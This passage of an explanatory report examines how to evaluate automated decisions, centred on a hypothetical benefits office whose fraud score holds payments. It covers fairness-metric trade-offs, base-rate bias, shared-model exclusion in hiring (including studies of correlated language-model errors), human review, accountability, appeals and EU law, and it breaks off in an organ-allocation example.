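Suppose a school can counsel 2% of its students and its predictor explains 4% of the variation, so that γ is 0.2. The ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.02, or 10, so a small increase in the share of students counselled does ten times as much good as an equal increase in γ. The school should therefore hire counsellors unless doing so costs more than ten times as much as the equal increase in γ. If it could already counsel half its students, the ratio would be 0.4 and better prediction would look more attractive. When the benefit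 is yes-or-no, such as whether someone finds work, the ratio is almost always higher, which favours wider access even more.

This explains how a poor predictor can be good enough, but the help may still not work. Liu and colleagues cite an observational study which suggested that Wisconsin's dropout warning system had little or no effect on students.

Perdomo limits the result to things that benefit most of the people who receive them, so it can't justify holding more applicants' payments. It could apply if the office instead phoned applicants with high scores and helped them correct their forms. A call does little harm to someone whose form is already correct, so phoning more people might well do more good than predicting more precisely whom to phone.

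### Why fairness measures conflict

The totals so far don't show which applicants wait. Suppose the office uses the lower threshold and its applicants belong to two groups, X and Y. In each group, 20% of the claims the model flags are bad, and it flags half of the bad claims.

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Bad claims | 800 (4%) | 1,200 (1.5%) |
| Bad claims found | 400 (50%) | 600 (50%) |
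| Applications flagged | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Flags that are right | 20% | 20% |
| Correct applications flagged | 1,600 of 19,200 (8.3%) | 2,400 of 78,800 (3.0%) |

The last row gives the false positive rate, the share of correct applications that the model flags. A person in group X who fills in the form correctly is almost three times as likely to wait needlessly as a person in group Y who also fills it in correctly.

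Nobody has to build in prejudice for this to happen. It follows from the base rates, which are the shares of bad claims in each group. Call the base rate b, the share of flags that are right (the precision) q, and the share of bad claims found r. For a group of N people:

1. There are b × N bad claims, and the model finds r × b × N of them.
2. For every q flags that are right, 1 − q are wrong. The number of false flags is therefore r × b × N × (1 − q) ÷ q.
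3. There are (1 − b) × N correct applications. Dividing the false flags by this number gives the false positive rate:

false positive rate = [b ÷ (1 − b)] × [(1 − q) ÷ q] × r

The false positive rate for group X is (0.04 ÷ 0.96) × (0.8 ÷ 0.2) × 0.5, or 8.3%. For group Y it is (0.015 ÷ 0.985) × (0.8 ÷ 0.2) × 0.5, or 3.0%. If the groups have the same q and r but different b, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model never flags a correct application or never finds a bad claim.

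The office could equalise the false positive rates by giving up something else. Suppose it sets a stricter threshold for group X and flags 865 applications there, 280 of them bad. The false positive rate in X falls to 3.0%. But 32% of the flags in X are now right compared with 20% in Y, and the office finds only 35% of the bad claims in X. Two people with the same score may also get different treatment because of their group. The office could instead flag more people in Y until the false positive rate there reached 8.3%. That would delay about 4,170 more correct applications and help nobody in X, so equal rates aren't always an improvement.

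The best-known dispute of this kind was about COMPAS, software that American courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. As Narayanan recounts, the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS's false positive rate, the share of people who didn't reoffend whom it had rated high-risk, was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. COMPAS does meet another standard, calibration, which requires a given score to mean the same probability of reoffending in every group. Calibration is closely related to equal precision and can also be incompatible with equal error rates when the groups' base rates differ.

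Both sides could therefore be right about the numbers. Equal precision matters to an official who wants a flag to mean the same thing for everyone, while the false positive rate matters to a person who has done nothing wrong and wants to know the risk of being flagged anyway. The second concern seems weightier in the benefits office, since applicants whose applications were correct bear the harm. But the office can't tell from a gap in the rates alone what it should change. Narayanan and his co-authors treat such measures as diagnostics, not as constraints that a system has to satisfy. Cutting the hold from six weeks to two days would leave both rates unchanged, but would help people in group X more than most adjustments to the threshold.

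### Where the base rates come from

The base rates in a real office's records depend on where its investigators have looked. Suppose 2% of applications in each group were bad, or 400 in X and 1,600 in Y. Investigators checked a random half of the applications from X and a random quarter of those from Y. They would have found about 200 bad claims in X and 400 in Y. If the office treats every unchecked application as correct, its records show a rate of 1% in X and 0.5% in Y. People in X appear twice as likely to submit a bad claim, although the true rate is the same in both groups.

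A model trained on these records would tend to give people in X higher scores. The office would then investigate more of them, find more bad claims there, and add the results to the records for the next model. Equal precision measured against the same records wouldn't expose the problem. The remedy is to check a random sample at the same rate in every group. DWP may be able to do this with its random control group. An evaluator should ask for that sample before accepting that a difference in base rates explains a difference in treatment.

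How widely the evaluator pools cases also matters. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained 4.2 million job applications that one company, pymetrics, had screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and planning, and a model then recommended them or not. Across all the applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones. The ratio is 0.90, well above the 0.8 below which American regulators start to suspect discrimination (the "four-fifths rule").

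When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6% of positions fell below that standard for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. These positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. The overall figure did not show this because other positions balanced them out. They point out that a vendor that recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses could have equal totals for men and women. A benefits office should similarly report its error rates for each benefit and district as well as for the whole country.

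### Rejected by everyone

A benefits claimant usually has only one office to deal with, but someone looking for work or a loan can try several employers or lenders. Having those alternatives gives applicants some protection against a bad rule, provided the others don't use the same one.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman argue that a single arbitrary refusal need not wrong anyone. They call a refusal arbitrary if the method behind it serves the decision-maker's aims badly. An employer that hires only people who enjoy puns will lose some good workers, but Creel and Hellman see no reason to think it has a duty to rejected candidates to pursue its own interests more efficiently. It may still wrong a candidate in another way, for example by discriminating against her because of her race or ignoring criteria it had promised to use.

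Creel and Hellman think the case changes when many employers use the same tool. This can lead to systemic exclusion, in which many institutions refuse the same person because they rely on the same or similar systems. Being shut out of most jobs or loans seriously damages someone's life, so it needs a justification. An arbitrary tool provides no justification, while a tool that picks good workers provides some. Creel and Hellman doubt that this is always enough, because picking good workers shows only that the employers are getting what they want.

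The first half of this argument doesn't excuse the benefits office, because Creel and Hellman are discussing fields such as hiring and lending, which have no fixed criteria for who should get what. The law defines who is entitled to a benefit, so withholding it from even one entitled person can wrong that person.

When employers share a tool, they can all wrongly reject the same people. Suppose 100,000 qualified people each apply to the same five employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 10% of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five reject a given person is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, so on average one person is rejected by all five. If the employers share one model, all five reject the same 10,000 people.

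| Wrongful rejections per person | People, with independent errors | People, with a shared model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59,049 | 90,000 |
| One | 32,805 | 0 |
| Two | 7,290 | 0 |
| Three | 810 | 0 |
| Four | 45 | 0 |
| Five | 1 | 10,000 |

Both columns contain 50,000 wrongful rejections, and each employer has the same error rate in both, so an audit of any one employer would find no difference between them. But the shared model wrongly rejects 10,000 people at all five employers, compared with one person when the errors are independent. The total number of rejections is a poor measure of the harm, because losing the last of five chances is usually much worse than losing the first.

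### How often errors coincide

Real employers fall somewhere between these extremes. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues followed the same people across employers. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation from pymetrics's models. Among those who applied to ten, 4% got none. For every number of applications, more people got no recommendation than would have if the decisions had been independent.

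For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment that had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected by every company they applied to matched what independent decisions would predict. The two datasets differ in many ways, including the kinds of job, so the comparison doesn't prove that the shared vendor caused the difference. But it plausibly could have, because pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, and some employers used the same model.

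Bommasani and colleagues also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them, but people can't apply everywhere. When the simulation limited applicants to positions connected with the ones they had chosen, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

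Employers now also use language models to read applications, and the models' errors may not be independent even when they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

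Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market using real CVs. Each firm picked a language model at random from a set of 20, used it to rank the applicants, and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked people at random, that figure would have been 0.3%. But all the firms used the same job description, so someone badly suited to the job would reasonably have ranked low at every firm.

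In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tried to separate agreement about qualifications from shared prejudice. They gave ten openly available models a job advert and two candidates, and asked which candidate to interview. They repeated each comparison with names and graduation dates that suggested a different race, gender or age. They counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other person more than half the time. If each model's preference were a coin toss, this would happen to about 1% of candidates.

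Bone and colleagues tested each model before and after post-training, when developers turn a system that continues text into one that follows instructions. The exclusion rate was 5.6% before post-training and 17.3% after. Most of the increase came from the models agreeing more about things other than race, gender and age, and Bone and colleagues think the models had become better at recognising qualifications. But after post-training the models were also 3.6% less likely to choose older candidates. Exclusion rates averaged 20.1% for the older group and 14.5% for the younger one. The models were small enough to run on a single chip and saw short profiles instead of full CVs, so the exact rates may not apply to the systems employers use.

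### Objections to the argument from exclusion

Some applicants should be rejected everywhere. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), which gave the first mathematical definition of this kind of uniform outcome, accepts that someone who hasn't passed the bar exam can justifiably be rejected from every job as a lawyer. This limits what the evidence can show. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of the applicants' ability, so they couldn't tell how many of the people rejected everywhere would have done the jobs well. In Bone and colleagues' results, the gap between age groups is better evidence of a wrong than the overall rate of 17.3%, because the qualifications stayed the same when the graduation date changed.

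Peng and Garg, as summarised by Kim and colleagues, raise another objection. Employers with a fixed number of jobs will hire about as many people whether or not they share a model. Under a shared model, the applicants it favours get several offers and can choose the job they like best, so applicants may do better on average. In the example above, 90,000 people can choose between all five employers if the employers share a model, compared with only 59,049 if their errors are independent.

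That is a good reply to the claim that a shared model makes the whole workforce worse off, but Creel and Hellman's complaint is about the 10,000 people who get no offers.

The hardest cases arise when the shared model is also more accurate. Suppose it wrongly rejects only 4% of qualified people. Wrongful rejections fall from 50,000 to 20,000, but 4,000 people are rejected by every employer, compared with one person if the errors were independent. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors, which suggests that employers could face this choice even if each buys a different model. Neither total is enough to decide which outcome is better. An evaluator would also have to decide how much worse it is to lose every chance than to lose one of several, and that depends on whether rejected people have some other way to get a job.

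Creel and Hellman propose a remedy that sometimes avoids the choice. Several models can be equally accurate overall while making mistakes about different people. If each employer picks one of them at random for each decision, a good candidate whom one model misjudges has a chance with the next employer, and the employers lose little or nothing. This works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes, so someone must first measure how much their mistakes overlap. No employer can do that from its own records, which is why Bone and colleagues want regulators to measure how closely different firms' biases match.

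For a benefits office, the evaluator can start by asking who else receives the score. If the office passes our applicant's flag to the agencies that help with her rent and heating, and they also stop paying while they wait for the result, she loses three payments because of one unopened letter.

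## Judging the institution that uses the system

The office needed someone who read the post and had the power to release a payment. Without such a person, that letter would have gone unopened even if the model had been more accurate. Measures of the model's accuracy or fairness don't show whether the office had such a person.

Narayanan argues more generally that fairness is a property of the whole process behind a decision, including the organisation, its staff and the people they decide about, and that looking for it in the algorithm alone is "effectively a category error". His example is COMPAS, which scores American defendants' risk of reoffending. Even if journalists had found no racial gap in its errors, we would still have to ask whether a court may jail people for crimes they haven't committed, and whether defendants can challenge a score they don't understand.

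### Why harms persist

Narayanan thinks that a decade of work on fair algorithms has prevented few harms, and he gives three causes.

A statistical gap is often only a symptom of an institution that works badly. Companies that sell hiring software advertise that it has passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has let outsiders test whether it predicts job performance. When journalists tried one tool that scores video interviews, adding a bookshelf to the background of the same video raised the score. That tool could still pass an audit that only compared men's scores with women's.

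Another cause is that people often can't get an explanation or appeal the decision. Organisations resist offering explanations and appeals because both require staff, and saving on staff was a major reason to automate. Narayanan describes vendors who promise full automation and then, when errors appear, point to fine print requiring a human to make the final decision.

The third cause is political disagreement. In 2016, Amazon chose which neighbourhoods would get free same-day delivery based, it said, on cost and efficiency. White residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in a neighbourhood that qualified. People disagree about how much of the country's history of racial inequality a delivery company should have to make up for. Narayanan thinks that scholars can invent a fairness measure to support almost any answer, and that the public has to settle the question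 through democratic politics.

He then compares how organisations work with and without algorithms:

| | Traditional bureaucracy | Algorithmic bureaucracy |
|---|---|---|
| Values and goals | Officials work them out while making policy, and don't state them explicitly | Someone has to state them explicitly |
| Policies | Categories, such as households below an income limit | Machine learning models, rules written in software, or both |
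| Decisions on individual cases | Caseworkers | People and software together |

Having to state the goals could be an improvement, since the public can't debate a goal it doesn't know about. But Narayanan warns that the choice of goals often falls to whoever is most persistent, or to developers who pick what is easiest to build. He says organ transplant algorithms have favoured maximising total benefit over other moral considerations, with little public debate.

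### What statistical audits have achieved

Narayanan's own examples show that audits of algorithms can do some good. Amazon scrapped a CV-screening tool that turned out to be biased against women. Police in Durham, England, changed a tool for assessing suspects after concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. Facebook built a system to reduce disparities in who sees its adverts. He credits public scrutiny and legal pressure for these changes, but the critics would have had much less evidence without the statistics.

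Statistics can also reveal a bad policy choice. Liu and colleagues describe software that selected patients for extra care by predicting their healthcare costs. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But when researchers audited the algorithm by comparing its scores with direct measures of illness, they found a large racial disparity. The disparity arose because Black patients had cost less to treat than white patients with similar needs. The fault the audit found was in the choice to predict cost, which is part of the policy.

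An algorithm's statistics are evidence about the process, and sometimes the best evidence available, so "category error" is too strong if it means that they have nothing to do with fairness. But Narayanan is right that good statistics can't show that an institution is fair, because they don't cover its powers, staff or appeals.

An evaluator can put these questions to the benefits office in order:

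| Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| May the office make this decision, and may it automate it? | The statute, any delegated powers, and the contract with the software supplier |
| Does prediction serve the office's aim better than another policy? | A comparison of what happens to applicants and to public money under each policy |
| Who has discretion? | What the software lets staff change, and who chose the target and threshold |
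| Does human review change outcomes? | The date of each review, how often reviewers disagree with the model, and second checks on a random sample |
| Who answers for errors? | A named official for each choice, with the power to change it |
| Can an applicant appeal in time? | The notices sent, the time appeals take, and their results |

### Authority to decide and authority to automate

Suppose you are much better with money than a friend who spends impulsively and makes risky investments. You would make better decisions about your friend's finances, but that doesn't entitle you to make them. Stone and Mittelstadt use this example in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* to separate three questions taken from the philosopher Seth Lazar: who holds a power, how they use it, and for what ends. Similarly, an office that is accurate, efficient and fair could still have no right to hold anyone's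 payment.

Stone and Mittelstadt are concerned with power that automation creates or moves. They don't think every new piece of software needs new authorisation. If the law already lets an insurer set premiums, the insurer may not need fresh permission to set them by computer. By contrast, when American courts adopted COMPAS, its developer, the private company Northpointe, gained influence over who goes to jail, and judges began relying on scores that were hard to examine. Himmelreich has objected that AI raises no new question of legitimacy when the state was already coercing people. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that a change in who holds power, or in what they can do with it, creates a new relationship, even if the amount of coercion stays the same.

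The evaluator can therefore check whether the system changes what the office can do to applicants or who makes its decisions. If the office moves its paper files to a database, the same officials still make the same decisions. If it lets a score stop a payment before any official has considered the file, it gains a new power over applicants. If the supplier chose the model's target, a company that no legislature authorised is helping to decide who waits. A statute that only requires the office to "administer" benefits is weak support for either change.

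Consent is a poor source of authority for the institution, because people can consent only to something they know about and can reasonably refuse, and our applicant has no other office to go to. Stone and Mittelstadt add that poor and marginalised people usually have the fewest alternatives, so they are the most likely to face systems they never agreed to. Public reason may justify a society's basic institutions, but Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that it can settle details such as how to trade false positives against false negatives. They are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, which gives citizens equal influence over the rules even when they disagree. It doesn't guarantee a fair result, because a legislature could authorise a cruel rule by a proper vote.

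Stone and Mittelstadt think popularity is poor evidence in an institution's favor, because people get used to the systems they depend on and tend to see software as objective. They point out that Volkswagen and Enron had good reputations until their misconduct came out. On this view, the office could not justify its fraud checks just by showing that the public supports them.

*What is Legitimate Decision Support?* (2022) sets a more demanding standard. Advisers must justify their advice in a way that convinces the person they are advising, and must actively seek as many and as varied counterarguments as possible. This would be a good standard for software suppliers to follow. But the supplier has to convince the office manager, who would still need the legal power to stop a payment.

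### Whether prediction is the right policy

An office may have the authority to use a model but no good reason to use it. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that one common kind of system, which they call "predictive optimization", should count as illegitimate until its developers show otherwise. These systems use machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual so that someone can make a decision about that person. The researchers collected 47 examples from 387 articles, reports and web pages, and studied eight of the most consequential, including COMPAS and tools for lending, hiring and child protection.

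They tested the eight systems against seven objections and found at least partial evidence for every objection in every system. The report has already covered two of these, unequal error rates and targets that don't match the goal. The others are:

- A good prediction may lead to a bad decision. A court that sets high bail because it predicts reoffending may make reoffending more likely.
- A model may meet different people from those it learned from. In some places that use one pretrial tool, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in its training data, so courts detain too many people.
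- Some outcomes are hard to predict at all. A simple formula with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS, which had 137.
- People may be unable to contest the decision.
- People change their behaviour to suit the measure. American officials rejected a plan to give kidneys to the patients who would gain the most years of life, partly because a patient whose kidneys failed younger would have had a better chance of a transplant.

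A supplier's own figures may not reveal these problems. Wang and colleagues recount that the healthcare company Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. An outside study later measured 0.63. According to Liu and colleagues, the model missed 67% of sepsis patients while producing alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes questions for an organisation deciding whether a predictive tool is justified, including whether the task suits prediction at all.

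The argument is limited by its evidence, much of which is partial. Wang and colleagues chose their eight systems because the stakes were high and documents were available. Their case for presuming that other systems fail too rests mainly on the claim that the flaws come from the way anyone builds such a model. The alternatives to prediction can also have flaws, since caseworkers can be inconsistent and prejudiced, and simple categories can be crude. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative, including switching it off, would do other serious harm.

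The benefits office only partly fits their definition. Its model estimates whether an application already contains an error, which an investigator can check within weeks, whereas nobody can check today whether a defendant will commit a crime next year. The difficulty of predicting the future therefore matters less here, but the objections about targets, training data and appeals still apply.

Wang and colleagues suggest alternatives such as simple categories and partial lotteries, in which everyone who meets a minimum standard has a chance. A lottery can't decide who gets a benefit that the law already grants, but it could decide whom the office checks. With the higher threshold from the last section, the office has these options:

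| Policy | Bad claims found | Correct applicants who wait |
|---|---|---|
| Hold and check the 2,000 flagged applications | 700 | 1,300 |
| Hold and check 2,000 random applications | About 40 | About 1,960 |
| Pay first, then check the 2,000 flagged applications | 700 | 0 |

The comparison strongly favours the model over the lottery, but it counts against the hold. Paying first also has a drawback, because the office would have to recover money from up to 700 people, some of whom made honest mistakes and have already spent it. But if the office can recover most of the money, it has little reason to make 1,300 people wait. The office could have missed this if it had tested only how well the model predicts, because the first and last rows use the same model.

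Researchers who study social programmes have long advised evaluating policies rather than welfare recipients. The office scores 100,000 applicants a year but never evaluates the hold. It could start by comparing applicants just above the threshold with those just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. Someone who scores 0.31 has much the same circumstances as someone who scores 0.29, but only the first waits six weeks. If many more of those just above the threshold fall behind on rent, the hold is probably the reason. The method shows the effect only near the threshold, and it is simplest to use when the score alone decides who waits, as it does here. Applicants could also report each year on how the office treats them, so that its records cover this as well as how people fill in forms.

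### Where discretion goes

The political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for officials who deal directly with the public, such as caseworkers, teachers and police officers. Their rules never cover every case, so they have to use judgment, and much of a policy's meaning in practice depends on how they use it. This discretion lets them make an exception for a struggling applicant, but some abuse it, for example by making exceptions for friends.

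Narayanan describes a Facebook content moderator who saw a photograph of a white family with a Black child, with a caption saying that a home is not a home without a pet. There was no pet in the picture. The moderator understood the insult, but the rules didn't cover insults made by combining a harmless picture with harmless words, and she couldn't persuade her manager to remove the post.

Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described in 2002 how computers shift discretion within a public agency. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials handle each case themselves. In a screen-level bureaucracy, they enter facts into a program that guides or largely determines the decision. In a system-level bureaucracy, the software handles routine cases from start to finish, and most of the remaining staff build the system, manage it or help the public use it. Discretion then belongs largely to the people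 who turn the law into software.

The benefits office is only partly system-level. Its investigators still judge whether a claim is valid, but the choices behind the hold belong to the people who set the threshold, chose the inputs and made the hold six weeks long, and they never meet an applicant.

Caseworkers who lose their discretion sometimes find ways to regain it. Liu and colleagues cite research on child welfare in which staff altered the information they entered to get the result they wanted. An evaluator who finds this should ask what the staff were trying to put right before treating it as misconduct. The altered records also no longer describe the families accurately, and the next model may be trained on them.

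A language model could read every employer's letter on the day it arrives and alert an investigator. But the office would still have to decide whether the letter is enough to release the money, and give someone the power to release it.

### Whether human review changes outcomes

Offices often defend an automated system by saying that a person makes the final decision. Evidence from American courts suggests that having a person decide can change the results a great deal or hardly at all.

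In June 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a pretrial risk score. Judges had to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail or give a reason for not doing so. In a study that Liu and colleagues summarise, Albright compared cases before and after the change. Judges became more lenient overall, but mostly towards white defendants. Before the law, Black and white defendants had received similar treatment. Afterwards, the increase in release without money bail was 30% greater for white than for Black defendants with low scores, and 62% greater for those with moderate scores.

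Researchers disagree about the reason. Stevenson, whom Narayanan quotes, found that judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their practice more than judges in racially mixed urban areas, and that within a county, releases rose by similar amounts for both groups. Albright found that Black defendants still had a 25% smaller increase after allowing for differences between judges. Stevenson measured releases and Albright measured bail conditions, so both could be right. In either case, the racial gap came partly from how judges used the scores, and an audit of the scores alone would have missed it.

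A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, found almost the opposite. For 30 months between 2017 and 2019, a computer calculated a risk score for every case, and chance determined whether the judge saw it. Liu and colleagues report that seeing the score made little difference to decisions overall, although judges became somewhat more lenient towards women. But judges who see a score in only some of their cases may get into the habit of ignoring it, so a trial that randomised judges instead of cases might have found a larger effect.

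Having a person review an automated system's decisions may not correct its mistakes. In a study that Narayanan cites, only 10% of judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently because those judges had information that it lacked. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone, though most of the tasks were unlike an official's work. Judges also often override scores for moral reasons, such as a young defendant's lower culpability, and a measure of predictive accuracy would count some of those overrides as mistakes.

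The benefits office can test its own reviewers. Of the 2,000 applications above the higher threshold, 700 are bad, so good reviewers should clear about 1,300. If they clear only 200 and refuse the other 1,800, at least 1,100 of the refusals are wrong. A real office doesn't know how many claims are bad, so it should have a second investigator re-examine a random sample without seeing the score or the first result. The evaluator should also check when the review takes place, because even perfect reviewers can't prevent the harm of a six-week wait if they don't open the file until week six.

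### Who answers when many people contributed

It is hard to say who is responsible for our applicant's six-week hold, because five people contributed to it and each can truthfully say that it wouldn't have happened without the others. A supplier decided that mismatched earnings should raise the score, a senior official approved the threshold, and a designer made the hold start automatically. A manager assigned nobody to check the post for held claims, and a clerk filed the letter without reading it.

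The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. He thought each official should answer for what they personally contributed, taking into account what they knew or should have known and what they could have done. He rejected always blaming the person at the top, because that punishes people for things they couldn't have known about and excuses everyone below them. He also rejected blaming the organisation as a whole, because then no individual has a reason to act differently next time.

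By that standard, the clerk is probably less responsible than the manager, who could have foreseen that people would send in evidence during a hold. But the clerk is easier to blame because their initials are on the file. Software makes this worse when the supplier says it provides only a score and the office says it followed the software.

The office can avoid some of this by naming, before the system starts, one person responsible for the target, one for the threshold and one for the post. Each needs the power to change the part they are responsible for. An official who signs off on a model but can't switch it off is there mainly to take the blame. Our applicant shouldn't have to wait for this inquiry to finish, because the office as a whole owes her the money, whichever of its staff made the mistake.

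### Appeals that arrive in time

Wang and colleagues say that to contest a decision, a person needs an explanation of it, access to the data and the relevant details of the model, and a way to get errors reviewed and corrected. None of the eight systems they examined seemed to provide this adequately. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, parents accused of fraud often had no way to correct the false information behind the accusation.

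At the benefits office, the timing of an appeal matters as much as access to one. If appeals take eight weeks and the hold lasts six, an appeal can't shorten the hold. A two-day check by someone who can release the money would help our applicant more than a full hearing in two months. The notice also has to be specific. She can't respond usefully to "Your claim is under review", but if the office tells her that her March and April earnings don't match, she can say that her employer has already written to explain.

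The number of appeals is hard to interpret. Few appeals could mean that the office makes few mistakes, or that applicants don't know they can appeal and don't have time because they are trying to borrow money for rent. An evaluator should contact a random sample of people who had a hold and didn't appeal, and ask why.

All this costs money, and Narayanan says nobody yet knows the best balance between protecting applicants and saving staff time. He suggests including the cost of human involvement when comparing models. If a slightly more accurate model is so much harder to explain that every appeal takes twice as long, the office may be better off with a simpler one.

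### How European law divides the work

European law uses both levels of evaluation. It gives individuals rights over particular decisions and gives organisations duties concerning whole systems.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

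The word "solely" seems to leave a large gap, because an organisation can pass a score to someone else and say that they make the decision. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this gap in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a score for a person, and the lender then refused that person credit. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the person could question only the lender, which usually can't explain how SCHUFA calculated the score.

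If the benefits office were in the EU, its automatic hold would probably fall under Article 22, since no official considers the case before the payment stops and six weeks without income is a significant effect. The office would need a law that authorised the hold and included safeguards. The SCHUFA ruling could also matter if the office passed its flag to the agencies that help with rent and heating. If those agencies relied heavily on the flag, the office couldn't easily claim that they alone had made the decision.

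A right like this depends on someone noticing a problem and complaining. Our applicant might win her case and leave the rule unchanged for everyone else. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, therefore puts duties on those who build and use "high-risk" systems, a category that includes systems public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. Under Article 27, public bodies and some private organisations must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most such systems. The assessment has to cover:

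- how the organisation will use the system, for how long and how often
- which groups of people it is likely to affect, and what harm it could do them
- how humans will oversee it
- what the organisation will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

The organisation has to notify the market surveillance authority and update the assessment when the facts change. But it writes the assessment itself, and Article 27 doesn't require the authority's approval before the system goes into use. An office could therefore describe the harm of a six-week hold accurately and still go ahead with the hold.

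The division between rights and duties isn't complete, because the GDPR also requires organisations to assess risky data processing in advance, and Article 86 of the AI Act lets people ask for an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. Under the 2024 text of the AI Act, most of the high-risk rules were to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits. Before relying on Article 27, an evaluator should check the amended text for the date it applies.

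### What an ethics-based audit can establish

Where the law requires little, an organisation can commission an ethics-based audit, which Mökander and colleagues describe as a structured way to check whether an organisation's or a system's behaviour is consistent with relevant principles or norms. An auditor can examine the reasoning behind decisions, the code, or the effects on people. In the benefits office, the auditor would learn from the reasoning that mismatched earnings raise the score, from the code that the hold starts automatically at 0.30, and from the effects that 1,300 people with correct applications wait.

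All of these checks could miss the letter. The office's manual might require staff to open all post within five days, and an auditor who compared the manual with the principles would find nothing wrong. To find out what happens in practice, the auditor has to pull a random sample of files and look for evidence that arrived before the money did. The office controls access to those files and may also be paying the auditor.

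An audit can also go out of date if the office retrains the model or loses half its investigators, which is why Mökander and colleagues favour continuous auditing over a single inspection.

The result also depends on the principles the auditor uses. Suppose the office has promised to "balance prompt payment against the protection of public money". The office could keep that promise with the threshold that delays 1,300 correct applicants or with the one that delays 4,000, so an auditor who judges the office by that promise would have to pass it in either case.

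## Justifying decisions to people with different values

An office that promises to "balance prompt payment against the protection of public money" names two values without deciding how much of one to give up for the other. To defend the threshold it picks, it needs reasons it can give to people who would have picked a different one.

Decisions are hard to justify to people with different values because basic values can conflict, people can disagree about them, and evaluators can be unsure which view is right. Each of these problems undermines a different kind of justification, though people often treat them as a single problem.

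### Conflict, disagreement and doubt

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values that cannot all be reduced to one. If this is true, someone can face a conflict of values without disagreeing with anybody. *Moral craft* (Parker, 2025) describes a deeply religious woman who has given up work to care for a child with a developmental disorder. Early in a second pregnancy, she learns that this child would have the same disorder. She believes that abortion is immoral, but also that she couldn't look after two such children well. After painful reflection, she ends the pregnancy. She has some regrets but still thinks she made the right choice.

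Parker uses cases like this to argue that people can choose thoughtfully between values that have no common measure. But they can't justify the choice by pointing to a total. An official who tells an applicant that holding her payment "scored higher" has already decided how much hardship a given sum of public money is worth, and pluralists deny that there is a correct rate for trading one against the other.

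Two people can reasonably disagree without either feeling torn. One official may be certain that stopping fraud matters most, while another is just as certain that paying on time does. Saying "this is the right answer" doesn't help, because both officials can say it, and so can an applicant who has thought about the question just as carefully.

Moral uncertainty is doubt about which moral view is correct. A committee can be uncertain in this way even when all its members agree, and then it can't defend a decision just by deriving it from a theory. Some philosophers suggest weighting each theory by how likely it is to be true. Suppose an evaluator is 60% confident that only the years of life a treatment adds matter, and 40% confident that only urgency matters. To combine the two theories, she has to know how many added years on the first count for as much as a given degree of urgency on the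 second. She can't work this out from either theory, because each gives the other's quantity no weight.

Solving one of these problems can leave the others unsolved. A vote can settle what to do when people disagree, but a doubtful evaluator still won't know who was right. More argument may reduce her doubt, but an applicant has no duty to accept a view just because the office has become surer of it.

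### One liver and two patients

All three problems arise in organ allocation, where giving a liver to one patient means withholding it from another. Suppose a liver is suitable for either of two patients, a 30-year-old whose liver disease came from drinking and a 62-year-old whose liver disease is inherited. For simplicity, assume both would survive at least five years after a transplant.

| Criterion | 30-year-old | 62-year-old | Who gets the liver |
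|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency (survival without a transplant) | 2.5 years | 0.5 years | 62-year-old |
| Years of life gained | 30 (from 2.5 to 32.5) | 12 (from 0.5 to 12.5) | 30-year-old |
| Years gained within the next five | 2.5 | 4.5 | 62-year-old |
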